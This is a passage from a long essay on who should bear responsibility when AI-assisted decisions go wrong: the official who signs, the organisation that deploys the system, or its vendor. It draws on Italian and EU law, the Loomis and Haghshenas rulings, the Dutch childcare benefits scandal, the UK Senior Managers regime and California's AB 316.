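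The phrase "the only one responsible" is ambiguous because the Italian word *responsabile* can describe either the official in charge of a procedure or someone who is liable for harm. Article 28 of Italy's constitution makes officials directly liable for acts that violate rights, and extends their civil liability to the state. An ordinary statute could not abolish that liability, so the word "only" probably stops officials from blaming the machine but does not free their employers from liability. A caseworker who reads Article 14 could understandably find it more alarming than this interpretation suggests.

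The law gives the person some help. Article 14 also requires administrations to ensure that people can find out how the AI works and trace its use, and to train the staff who use it, but they must do this with their existing staff and money. Article 24 instructs the government to draw up rules on criminal liability that take account of how much control a person actually had over the system. Parliament therefore recognised that control varies, though Article 14 makes the person solely responsible without mentioning how much control they had.

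Article 7 allows AI to support diagnosis and treatment but leaves the decision to doctors in every case. Patients have a right to know that AI was used. FNOMCeO, the national doctors' federation, sent the article to its provincial presidents under the heading "Atto medico" (medical act) in its *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025).

American guidance for doctors is more specific about what answering involves. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, advised that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Doctors who follow a recommendation should be ready to give a reason, and those who depart from one should record why. This is fair in that it requires reasons for either choice and doesn't assume that the AI was right. But it assumes that the person deciding was free to choose the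 tool, which hospital staff often aren't and loan officers almost never are.

### Loomis, Haghshenas and the courts that went further

Courts had reached similar conclusions earlier. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores, ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because the developer kept the program's method secret, so he couldn't challenge its accuracy.

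The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also warn that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that studies suggest the program may rate minority offenders as higher risks than it should. The court accepted the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, although neither Loomis nor anyone else had a way to test it.

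Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but was troubled by how little the court understood about COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let the developer file a brief. A judge who can't find out what a score means can still give other reasons for a sentence, but will struggle to say how much the score mattered.

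Canada's Federal Court went further in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). A visa officer had refused a work permit after using Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to view and process applications. The applicant argued that nobody could call the decision reasonable until the government explained how the software affected outcomes. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is a spreadsheet-based tool without AI, but the court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input. It still held that the use of AI was irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to review that decision. It said that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

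The court attributed the decision to the officer, so the department didn't have to explain what Chinook did. Oddly, nobody asked the officer to explain in court how they had used it either.

The Michigan Court of Appeals followed *Loomis* in *People v. Younglove* (2019) and rejected a due process challenge to COMPAS. Other courts have examined the advice itself. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled for a defendant who wasn't allowed to see the full risk assessment a judge had relied on to impose stricter probation. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court found that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to use accurate information by relying on risk tools without checking whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that, under data protection law, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision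 if a lender draws strongly on it.

These rulings are consistent with the claim that the person who decides must answer. The judges in Kansas and Ottawa still treated officials as the decision-makers, but they didn't assume that an official's signature settled whether the advice was sound. This seems the better approach, because the more someone relies on a score, the less a court learns by examining only that person's stated reasons.

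### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the best-known objection to this view. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the companies behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

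One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about their errors. Elish pointed out that years of automated flying had given pilots less practice at manual control, and that the cockpit gave this crew confusing signals when they most needed clear ones.

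The law may encourage the same pattern. Botero Arcila cites research by Ryan Calo, which found that American courts tend to hold the human in the loop liable for automated systems, rather than the company that designed or deployed them. An expert group convened by the European Commission similarly concluded that European liability laws tend to assume that whoever is at the front end, such as a driver, is in full control.

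Defenders can reply that the person operating the system is sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. That looks like a crumple zone, since Uber had designed a job in which one person watched an empty road for hours. But federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture, so it was possible to blame both.

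Elish's argument is therefore strongest against rules that make one person answer for everything. It is weaker against a rule under which the loan officer answers only for what a careful officer could have done in six minutes, and the manager answers for allowing only six minutes. Courts can draw this distinction under ordinary negligence law, at least in principle, but a claimant who knows only the officer's name may never get the case that far.

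### What the officer would need to know

Andreas Matthias described the opposite danger, a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can rightly be blamed. He concluded that if no human can predict or control what a learning system does, society must either stop using such systems or accept this gap.

A defender can accept all this and still hold the loan officer to account. Matthias's argument is about what the machine does, but the officer refused the loan. The argument applies to AI-assisted decisions only if unpredictable advice leaves people unable to understand their own decisions.

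Baum and colleagues start from a widely held condition on moral responsibility, that a person is responsible for doing something only if they are in a position to know they are doing it. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Suppose Herbert rejects April on the advice of an accredited system with a hidden bias against black women. He knows he is rejecting her but not that he is discriminating against her, and without an explanation of the advice he has no way to find out. He is therefore responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination, which is what April most wants someone to answer for.

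Herbert is in a worse position when the system's advice conflicts with his own judgment. Suppose he has read the ten best applications himself and placed April in the top three, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased. It may also have detected that people with April's mix of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, in which case Herbert's reasons for hiring her are reasons not to. Since he can't tell which is true, either choice is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice is pointless when it confirms what Herbert already thought, and that when it contradicts him it can undermine the responsibility he was there to bear.

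One proposal is that systems should give reasons, as a human adviser would. A list of the factors that counted most might be enough. If Herbert saw that the system had relied on April's college, hobbies and postcode, he might realise that together they indicated her race. In the loan case, a one-line note that the estimate depended mainly on one unpaid debt would have given the officer a reason to open the letter.

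One reply is that Herbert doesn't need reasons if he knows the system's track record. If the system had been right in 80 of the last 100 disagreements, following it would not be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues accept this, but note that the person and the system may have equally good records, and that nobody may know whether past hires were the best available.

A tougher reply is that people who rely on advice they can't understand have chosen their ignorance and should answer for that choice. This is persuasive for a surgeon who buys a tool and uses it without testing it. It is much less persuasive for an officer whose employer installed the system, and Herbert had good grounds for trusting an accredited product. The applicant's letter, which was attached to the file, is better evidence against the loan officer. By reading it, the officer could have learned about the false debt without understanding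 the system.

Baum and colleagues want a person to make most high-stakes decisions so that somebody can answer for them. But if they are right, a law like Italy's treats the person who decides fairly only when the system gives that person something they can assess. Their argument covers only moral responsibility, and they leave open whether the law should make companies pay regardless of blame.

### Whose judgement does the decision express?

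The person may also be answering for somebody else's values. The bank set its 12% cut-off by weighing an £800 profit on a repaid loan against a £6,000 loss on a default. That calculation leaves out the cost to the applicant, who may have to pay £900 more to borrow elsewhere. If the bank counted a reliable borrower's £900 as equal to its own money, lending would be worthwhile whenever 1,700(1 − *p*) > 6,000*p*, where *p* is the probability of default, and the cut-off would rise to about 22%. The applicant would then have got the loan even with the false debt and the 20% estimate. The officer who signed the refusal had no say in whether the applicant's cost counted, and the recommendation on the screen did not show that anyone had made that choice.

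In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall criticised IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments, for favouring longer survival. Some patients would accept a shorter life to have fewer side effects. A doctor who recommends the program's top treatment may appear to be giving a medical opinion while passing on a value judgement that doctor and patient have not discussed.

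Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe how this happens in government. Caseworkers once met citizens and had wide discretion over their cases. Digital systems moved much of that discretion to the IT experts who turn legislation into software and to the analysts who handle the data. Many of them work for private contractors, and the public seldom sees what they do. Citizens who question the caseworker may therefore be questioning someone who can no longer decide what matters.

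The usual defence is that officials have always applied other people's values. Judges enforce statutes they would have voted against, and we ask only whether they applied them properly. The comparison holds as long as the values are written down where someone can dispute them. A lending policy with a stated cut-off meets that test if the bank shows it to someone outside the bank. A model that has learned from thousands of past decisions may not, because nobody ever had to state the values behind those decisions.

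This shift of discretion is the main cause of the gap in public accountability, one of the four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. They point out that large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machine learning.

A rule that the person who decides must answer does little to close three of the four gaps. It provides a person to blame, but that person may have a good excuse. It does not enable a doctor to explain a diagnosis that came from an opaque system. It also sends the public's questions to the caseworker instead of the people who wrote the software. The rule could do more for the fourth gap, the lack of awareness or motivation to prevent harm, because people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to prepare for it. However, they also need training and enough independence to resist their superiors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call attempts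 to close the gaps by changing liability rules alone "legal solutionism."

### The sceptics

Some philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that the gap appears only if we treat responsibility as a single thing with rigid conditions. In practice, people hold one another responsible by asking for reasons, judging character, demanding amends and insisting on better conduct in future. Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to accommodate new technology. An officer who couldn't have known about the false debt may not deserve blame, but can still explain the refusal, apologise and get the file corrected.

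In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who believe in a responsibility gap to specify when it occurs and explain why it would matter. Königs thinks it is much less clear when the gap occurs than they suppose. If a machine reduces total harm, it may be worth accepting that nobody is to blame for the harm that remains. People already accept many accidents that are nobody's fault.

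Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller used bridges to make a related point in 2016. Bridges occasionally collapse even though engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the standards of care for bridges are settled, whereas the dispute about AI is largely over what the standards should be.

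An example from Lang and colleagues tests these positions well. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong. The radiologist defers to it and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Without the AI, the radiologist would have trusted their own judgement.

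A sceptic can say that the radiologist did what the evidence supported, so the outcome was tragic but nobody did wrong. Another sceptic, Ezio Di Nucci, would hold whoever delegated the task responsible, in this case the radiologist. Hospital staff who use software to run a weighted lottery for scarce treatment are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board.

Lang and colleagues accept neither answer. They think the first assumes that following the accepted standard of care is always morally sufficient. They also think Di Nucci's comparison fails, because the hospital staff had already decided to allocate treatment by chance, whereas the radiologist was still working out what to believe. They propose that people voluntarily take responsibility even when they aren't to blame. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the decision and make amends for the harm,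 while the developers would anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring.

The sceptics have the stronger argument for most AI-assisted decisions. A person made the decision, other people chose and built the system, and in a case like the refused loan it is easy to name things several of them should have done. Königs's question about when a gap really occurs is hard to answer here. The radiologist's case comes closest to a gap, but doctors made reasonable mistakes that killed patients before AI, and it is not clear that someone must be to blame for every such death.

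The sceptics show that somebody can usually answer for a decision, but not that it should be the person who signed. If blame can always be traced to whoever took an unreasonable risk, the person to blame for the refused loan may well be the manager who allowed six minutes per file, rather than the officer.

### The facts on which the dispute turns

Much of the disagreement is about how advice affects people's judgment. Recital 15, *Haghshenas* and Article 14 of the Italian law all treat the human assessment as separate from the machine's output. That is reasonable if officers who see a wrong recommendation often notice and reject it. If most of them follow it, as some experiments on automation bias suggest, the assessment is partly a product of the advice. Which response is more common probably depends on how much time people have, what the screen shows them, and what happens to those who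 disagree.

Baum and colleagues also rely on the prediction that people who can be blamed will decide more carefully, but such people might instead become more defensive. A doctor who expects a jury to be harsher on someone who overrode the machine has a reason to follow it even when it seems wrong, and liability would then make the human check less useful. Mock-jury studies can test whether juries are harsher in such cases.

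The fairness of holding a particular officer accountable depends on whether the letter was open on the screen, whether the officer knew that one debt accounted for most of the estimate, and whether they would have refused without the recommendation. If nobody can establish these facts afterwards, a court must either presume that the officer was in control or let the officer off for lack of proof.

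## The case that the organisation using the system must answer

The case for holding the organisation accountable starts with what the bank decided before the loan officer opened the file. The bank chose the system, the cut-off, the six minutes per file, how much training officers got and what happened to those who often disagreed with the system. Agreeing might take one click, while disagreeing might mean writing reasons, defending them to a manager and still finishing the day's files. The bank could have improved the chances of everyone whose credit file contained a previous tenant's debt, whereas the officer could have helped only this applicant.

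This view also makes some facts easier to prove. The applicant may never find out whether the officer read the letter, but the six-minute allowance applied to every officer and probably appears in a staffing plan.

### Vicarious liability and organisational fault

An organisation can be liable for its employee's wrong or for its own. Under vicarious liability, an employer must compensate people for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, directs it, and can insure against its risks. If the applicant proved that the officer carelessly ignored the letter, the bank would have to pay.

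However, vicarious liability depends on the employee having done something wrong. If it was reasonable for the officer to follow the system, the officer did nothing wrong and the bank is not vicariously liable. AI advice therefore weakens this claim as much as it weakens a claim against the officer personally.

Organisational fault avoids the difficulty because it concerns the bank's own carelessness in buying, staffing or supervising. The applicant could argue that a reasonable bank would have tested how the system handled disputed debts, or would have told officers to pause any refusal that depended on one. The applicant would still have to show that such a step would probably have changed the outcome. Either claim would also be harder in England because courts there seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. A data protection claim might work better, as might a complaint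 to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation.

Liability could also change how much time the bank gives officers for each application. Suppose it gave them two more minutes for each of its 50,000 applications a year. At £30 an hour, this would cost about £50,000. Suppose too that the extra time prevented 100 of the 200 wrongful refusals, and that these applicants had a true default risk of 6%. The bank would earn an average of £392 on each loan, or £39,200, so the extra time would not pay for itself. But the 100 applicants would save £90,000 in interest. If the bank had to compensate people for wrongful refusals, the extra time would be worth £129,200 to it, which is more than the time would cost. Liability would have this effect only if the applicants received compensation, and few people sue over £900.

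Organisational fault is easier to prove when it is clear who was responsible for the task that went undone. According to Agyei (2026) in *Beyond the algorithm*, it is often unclear who in a hospital is responsible for procuring, validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Agyei calls this an "accountability vacuum" but does not mean that no law applies.

### Green's argument against relying on the human check

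Many governments let officials use algorithms only if a person oversees the result. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

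Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so the promised human check often fails. Second, belief in the check makes flawed systems acceptable. An agency can adopt a system it would not trust without human oversight, then blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

One of Green's examples is *Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling on risk scores in sentencing. Green argues that there is no reason to show a judge a score that is never allowed to change a decision, and that if the score is allowed to change one, the court should have examined its quality more closely.

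Another example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The system's vendors blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors should answer for its adoption, and that blaming the detective alone creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If the error rate was known inside the force, the detective still had a strong reason to distrust the match, and Green accepts that staff should not be completely immune.

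Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the argument to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing because the phrase makes a system sound safe without any evidence that the person affects the result.

### Green's proposal, and objections to it

Green would make agencies justify a system before using it. They would first have to show in writing that the use is acceptable, since better accuracy can't justify violating rights. They would then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software can do most of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. Otherwise people should decide alone, except in mixed cases where tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

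The tests would study people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use the system. If people could not provide the promised oversight, the agency could not rely on it. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

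The bank could run a similar test by planting 50 false debts among old files, attaching letters explaining them, and giving officers six minutes per file. If they caught only five, the bank would know before buying the system that its human check did not work. It would also have trouble blaming an officer who later missed a false debt.

Some of the evidence on human checks is less bleak than Green's conclusion, as Green partly acknowledges. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation can also improve the result. Green says it is an open question how much such methods can help, but doubts that they can remove the problem.

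A second objection is that testing takes time, and unaided officials also make mistakes. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately and consistently than public servants. If a good system spends two years awaiting approval, some people will suffer from worse human decisions in the meantime. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms.

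The proposal also barely covers what happens after approval. When a decision goes wrong, an agency might blame the council's vote, much as it now blames the officer. Voters may also approve of harsh systems. Dutch politicians had wanted tougher action against benefit fraud for years before the tax authority adopted its risk model, so a public vote might well have approved the model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

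The Dutch state reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a mistake can leave a family in debt. In 2013 the tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to be wrong.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model worked. Its developers compared past applications that had proved correct or incorrect, and the model continued to learn in use. It scored each new application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it got higher scores. The authority automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent those with the highest scores to civil servants for review.

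Those civil servants were not told why an application had scored highly, but they could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however small. When the model selected a family, its payments stopped immediately, and a missing signature could be enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. If it reclaimed more than €3,000 from someone labelled a fraudster, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let them repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

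A conscientious reviewer could have refused to treat a missing signature as fraud. But reviewers did not choose the risk factors, write the repayment rules or set the recovery target, and they could not see that citizenship had raised a score. The scandal is therefore strong evidence for holding the organisation accountable, but weaker evidence about AI, because the harsh rules would have ruined families however the authority had selected them. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Some individuals also behaved badly independently of the model, such as the civil servants who called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

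In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. In 2021 the data protection regulator imposed a €2.75 million fine over the use of nationality data. The regulator set aside its usual limit of €1 million per breach, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. The Enforcement Tracker database lists the Minister of Finance as the party fined. In 2022 the regulator imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, for a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). That year a minister admitted that there had been institutional racism in fraud detection (DutchNews.nl, 2022).

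Compensation has cost far more than the fines. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By October 2026 about 70,000 people had applied and the government had recognised 44,000 of them as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The budget was approaching €12 billion. Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge, was one of the officials who warned about the injustice early on. She hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

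That may be optimistic. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that one foundation that helps settle claims for additional losses was handling about 300 a month and needed to handle at least 675. The courts are also still working out how far the state's liability extends. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), asked the government about a ruling of 25 November 2026 in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children.

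### Naming a senior manager in advance

British financial firms must name the responsible individuals before any harm occurs, whereas in the Dutch case the search for them began afterwards. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis, has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out which parts of the business that person is responsible for. Firms must certify every year that certain other staff are fit for their jobs. Most remaining staff, probably including the loan officer, must follow conduct rules such as acting with due skill, care and diligence.

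When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can hold a senior manager responsible only if it shows that the breach occurred in that manager's area and that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In the loan case, the regulator might ask whether the head of lending had seen complaints about previous tenants' debts and left the six-minute allowance in place. The head of lending would not have to answer for the officer's failure to read the letter. This approach combines two of Bovens's answers to the problem of many hands, because it starts with the person at the top but judges that person by their own conduct.

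In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority used these rules to fine the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier of a new computer platform was ready. When the bank moved its customers to the platform in 2018, many of them could not use their accounts. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts an AI vendor's assurances too readily could face the same criticism.

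It is less clear how well a manager must understand an AI system. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance that would cover this question too, as Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported. The committee also criticised regulators for a "wait and see" approach, but it cannot impose legal obligations, as the law firm HFW's *AI in financial services* points out.

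In their responses, published in April, the regulators pointed to 2024 guidance on how the existing rules, including the Senior Managers regime, apply to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Together with the FCA's October examples and November reminder, this guidance makes it hard for a manager to argue that nobody at the firm is responsible for the AI. It is less helpful on whether a manager can rely on the vendor's test results or the bank must run its own tests.

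The regime does little directly for the refused applicant. Fines on managers do not go to customers, and the applicant has no right to question the head of lending. The regime's main value is that it gives a senior person a reason to ask about disputed debts before anyone complains.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm. The section defines AI broadly enough to cover most systems that learn from data to produce scores or recommendations, and "used" plainly covers a deployer such as the bank.

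The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law does not create a new right to compensation. A claimant must still establish liability in the ordinary way, for instance under the existing duty to take ordinary care to avoid injuring others (California Legislature, 2025). Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

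AB 316 probably applies to AI-assisted decisions but changes little in practice. If the bank were in California, it could not defend itself by saying that the software had refused the loan on its own, but it would have little reason to say so, because an officer signed the refusal. It would more likely argue that the officer relied reasonably on a good system, or that the vendor had concealed a defect, and AB 316 allows both arguments. The vendor could argue that the officer's decision caused the harm rather than its product. AB 316 allows this too, because it is an argument about causation.

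The law may even encourage vendors to add a person with only apparent control, since they can still blame that person but can no longer blame the machine's autonomy. Botero Arcila saw the same incentive in the EU's liability proposal. A similar law would affect assisted decisions only if it stopped companies from treating a person's approval as a complete defence when that person had no realistic chance to notice the error.

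### Does organisational liability let individuals off?

Vicarious liability makes the employer liable alongside the employee, which in law usually meets the objection that careless individuals escape if the organisation pays. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords even allowed an employer to recover damages from a lorry driver who had carelessly injured a colleague. British insurers later agreed not to pursue employees this way except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct, so in practice employees seldom pay.

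Employees can still lose their jobs, licences or promotions. An employer that has paid for a mistake also has a reason to find out who made it. But the employer may prefer to blame the officer rather than the six-minute allowance, so an outside forum should examine management's choices before it accepts management's account of the employee.

The objection is more serious for public bodies. If a bank pays, its shareholders lose money and may replace the managers. When the Dutch state pays €12 billion, the cost is roughly €670 for each resident, and almost none of them had anything to do with the scandal. A fine on the Minister of Finance mostly moves money from one part of the state to another. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned, but he was leading a new one a year later.

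If the state does not compensate the families, they bear the loss themselves. They are also members of the public, and there are far fewer of them than there are taxpayers. Spreading the cost across all taxpayers seems fairer, because the state acted in their name and voters can at least remove the politicians responsible. Compensation from public money is therefore justified even if it deters nobody.

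But compensation has to be accurate, and the Dutch scheme has struggled with this. At least 20,000 parents who were not really victims received €30,000 or more, according to sources of the newspaper *NRC* cited in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The government will not reclaim the money. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the errors delayed help for the real victims.

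Liability can also make an organisation less willing to account for itself. The national ombudsman warned about the benefits office in 2017, but DutchNews.nl reported that the office avoided recognising the problem or apologising because it feared admitting liability. Legislators could reduce this problem by providing that an apology is not an admission of liability, as some countries do.

Deterrence requires more personal accountability. A public-sector version of the Senior Managers regime could require one named official to approve the risk factors, the information reviewers received and the recovery target. That official would face a penalty for failing to take reasonable steps, while the state would compensate the families. Green's written justification would also help here, because it would record what the official knew when approving the system.

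Even a careful organisation may be unable to find some faults. If the bank tests the product, trains its officers and gives them plenty of time, it may still refuse good applicants because of a defect that only the vendor could have detected. Making the bank pay would compensate those applicants, but the bank could not repair the model.

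## The case that the developer or vendor must share liability

Some faults occur in every copy of a product, and only its maker can remove them. In the refused-loan case, the vendor designed a screen that recommended refusal without showing that one unpaid debt had largely determined the score. People who want vendors and developers to share liability argue that this design helped cause the refusal, along with the officer's haste and the bank's six-minute allowance.

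### One flaw, forty lenders

A vendor usually knows more about its product's errors than any customer, because it has tested the model and hears complaints from many lenders. It often sets thresholds too. The invented bank chose its own 12% cut-off, but a vendor whose software labels job applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" may have decided where each label begins.

Suppose 40 lenders of the bank's size use the scoring product, and each wrongly refuses 200 applicants a year over a previous tenant's debt. Those 8,000 people pay £7.2 million a year in extra interest. If the vendor spent £300,000 on a warning that prevented half the errors, it would save applicants £3.6 million a year. A lender that built the same warning itself would spend £300,000 to save its own applicants £90,000 a year. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place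 the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which in this example is the vendor.

A shared product also makes it harder for an applicant to go elsewhere. The refused applicant found another lender, but at a higher rate. If the other lenders had used the same product and the same credit file, they might all have refused.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue more broadly in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that legislators often add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, wrongly assuming that the pair will have the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". People and machines working together also make errors that neither would make alone, such as when an officer skips the file because the score looks precise.

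Crootof and colleagues therefore argue that the law should regulate the combined system, starting with the person's role. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing the process down and taking the blame. An officer who is there to correct errors, unlike one who is there only to take the blame, needs the original documents and time to read them.

Vendors design both the software and the screen through which people use it. The US Food and Drug Administration already expects makers of many medical devices to test them with representative users and to fix displays that lead to dangerous mistakes. A similar rule for lending software would have vendors test their screens with loan officers who spend six minutes on each file. Crootof and colleagues are mainly concerned with regulation, so their argument supports lawsuits against vendors only indirectly, by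 treating a misleading screen as a fault in the product even if a more careful officer would have overcome it.

### Directive 2024/2853

The European Union has made it easier to sue the makers of defective software. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must put it into national law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes it as what remains after the Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive. If a state misses the deadline, claimants there must rely on the old law until it complies, because they cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

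The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and how any ability to keep learning affects it. Foreseeable use matters for AI advice because a manufacturer that knows hurried doctors follow its system's recommendations can't easily assume they will check each one. But a wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. If a system misses three tumours in 100 and specialists miss five, it may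 be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, and a patient whose tumour it missed may have no claim.

Article 9 deals with evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Article 10 then lets courts presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

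- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It can presume either or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

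The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even if someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If a radiologist follows a defective system and orders no biopsy, the patient's family can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer. Recital 15 of the withdrawn proposal took nearly the opposite position, excluding cases where the system only gave advice.

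The main limit is the kind of harm covered. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data that people don't use professionally and damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work. Financial losses count if they result from one of these harms, such as lost income when an injured person can't work. According to recital 24, purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves.

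| What happens after someone follows a defective system's advice | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A doctor misses a tumour and the patient dies | Yes, as death |
| A plumber replaces the wrong valve and a flat floods | Yes, as damage to property |
| A technician wipes a family's photographs | Yes, as loss of data |
| An official stops a parent's benefits and the parent develops a diagnosed depression | Possibly, as psychological injury |
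| A loan officer refuses a good applicant, who pays £900 more elsewhere | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A recruiter rejects an applicant because of a biased score | No, because lost wages and discrimination don't count by themselves |

Wrongful refusals of loans, jobs and benefits harm people mainly by depriving them of money or treating them unequally. The new directive therefore helps patients most and does very little for the applicants and claimants whom many AI-assisted decisions affect.

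### Botero Arcila's proposal

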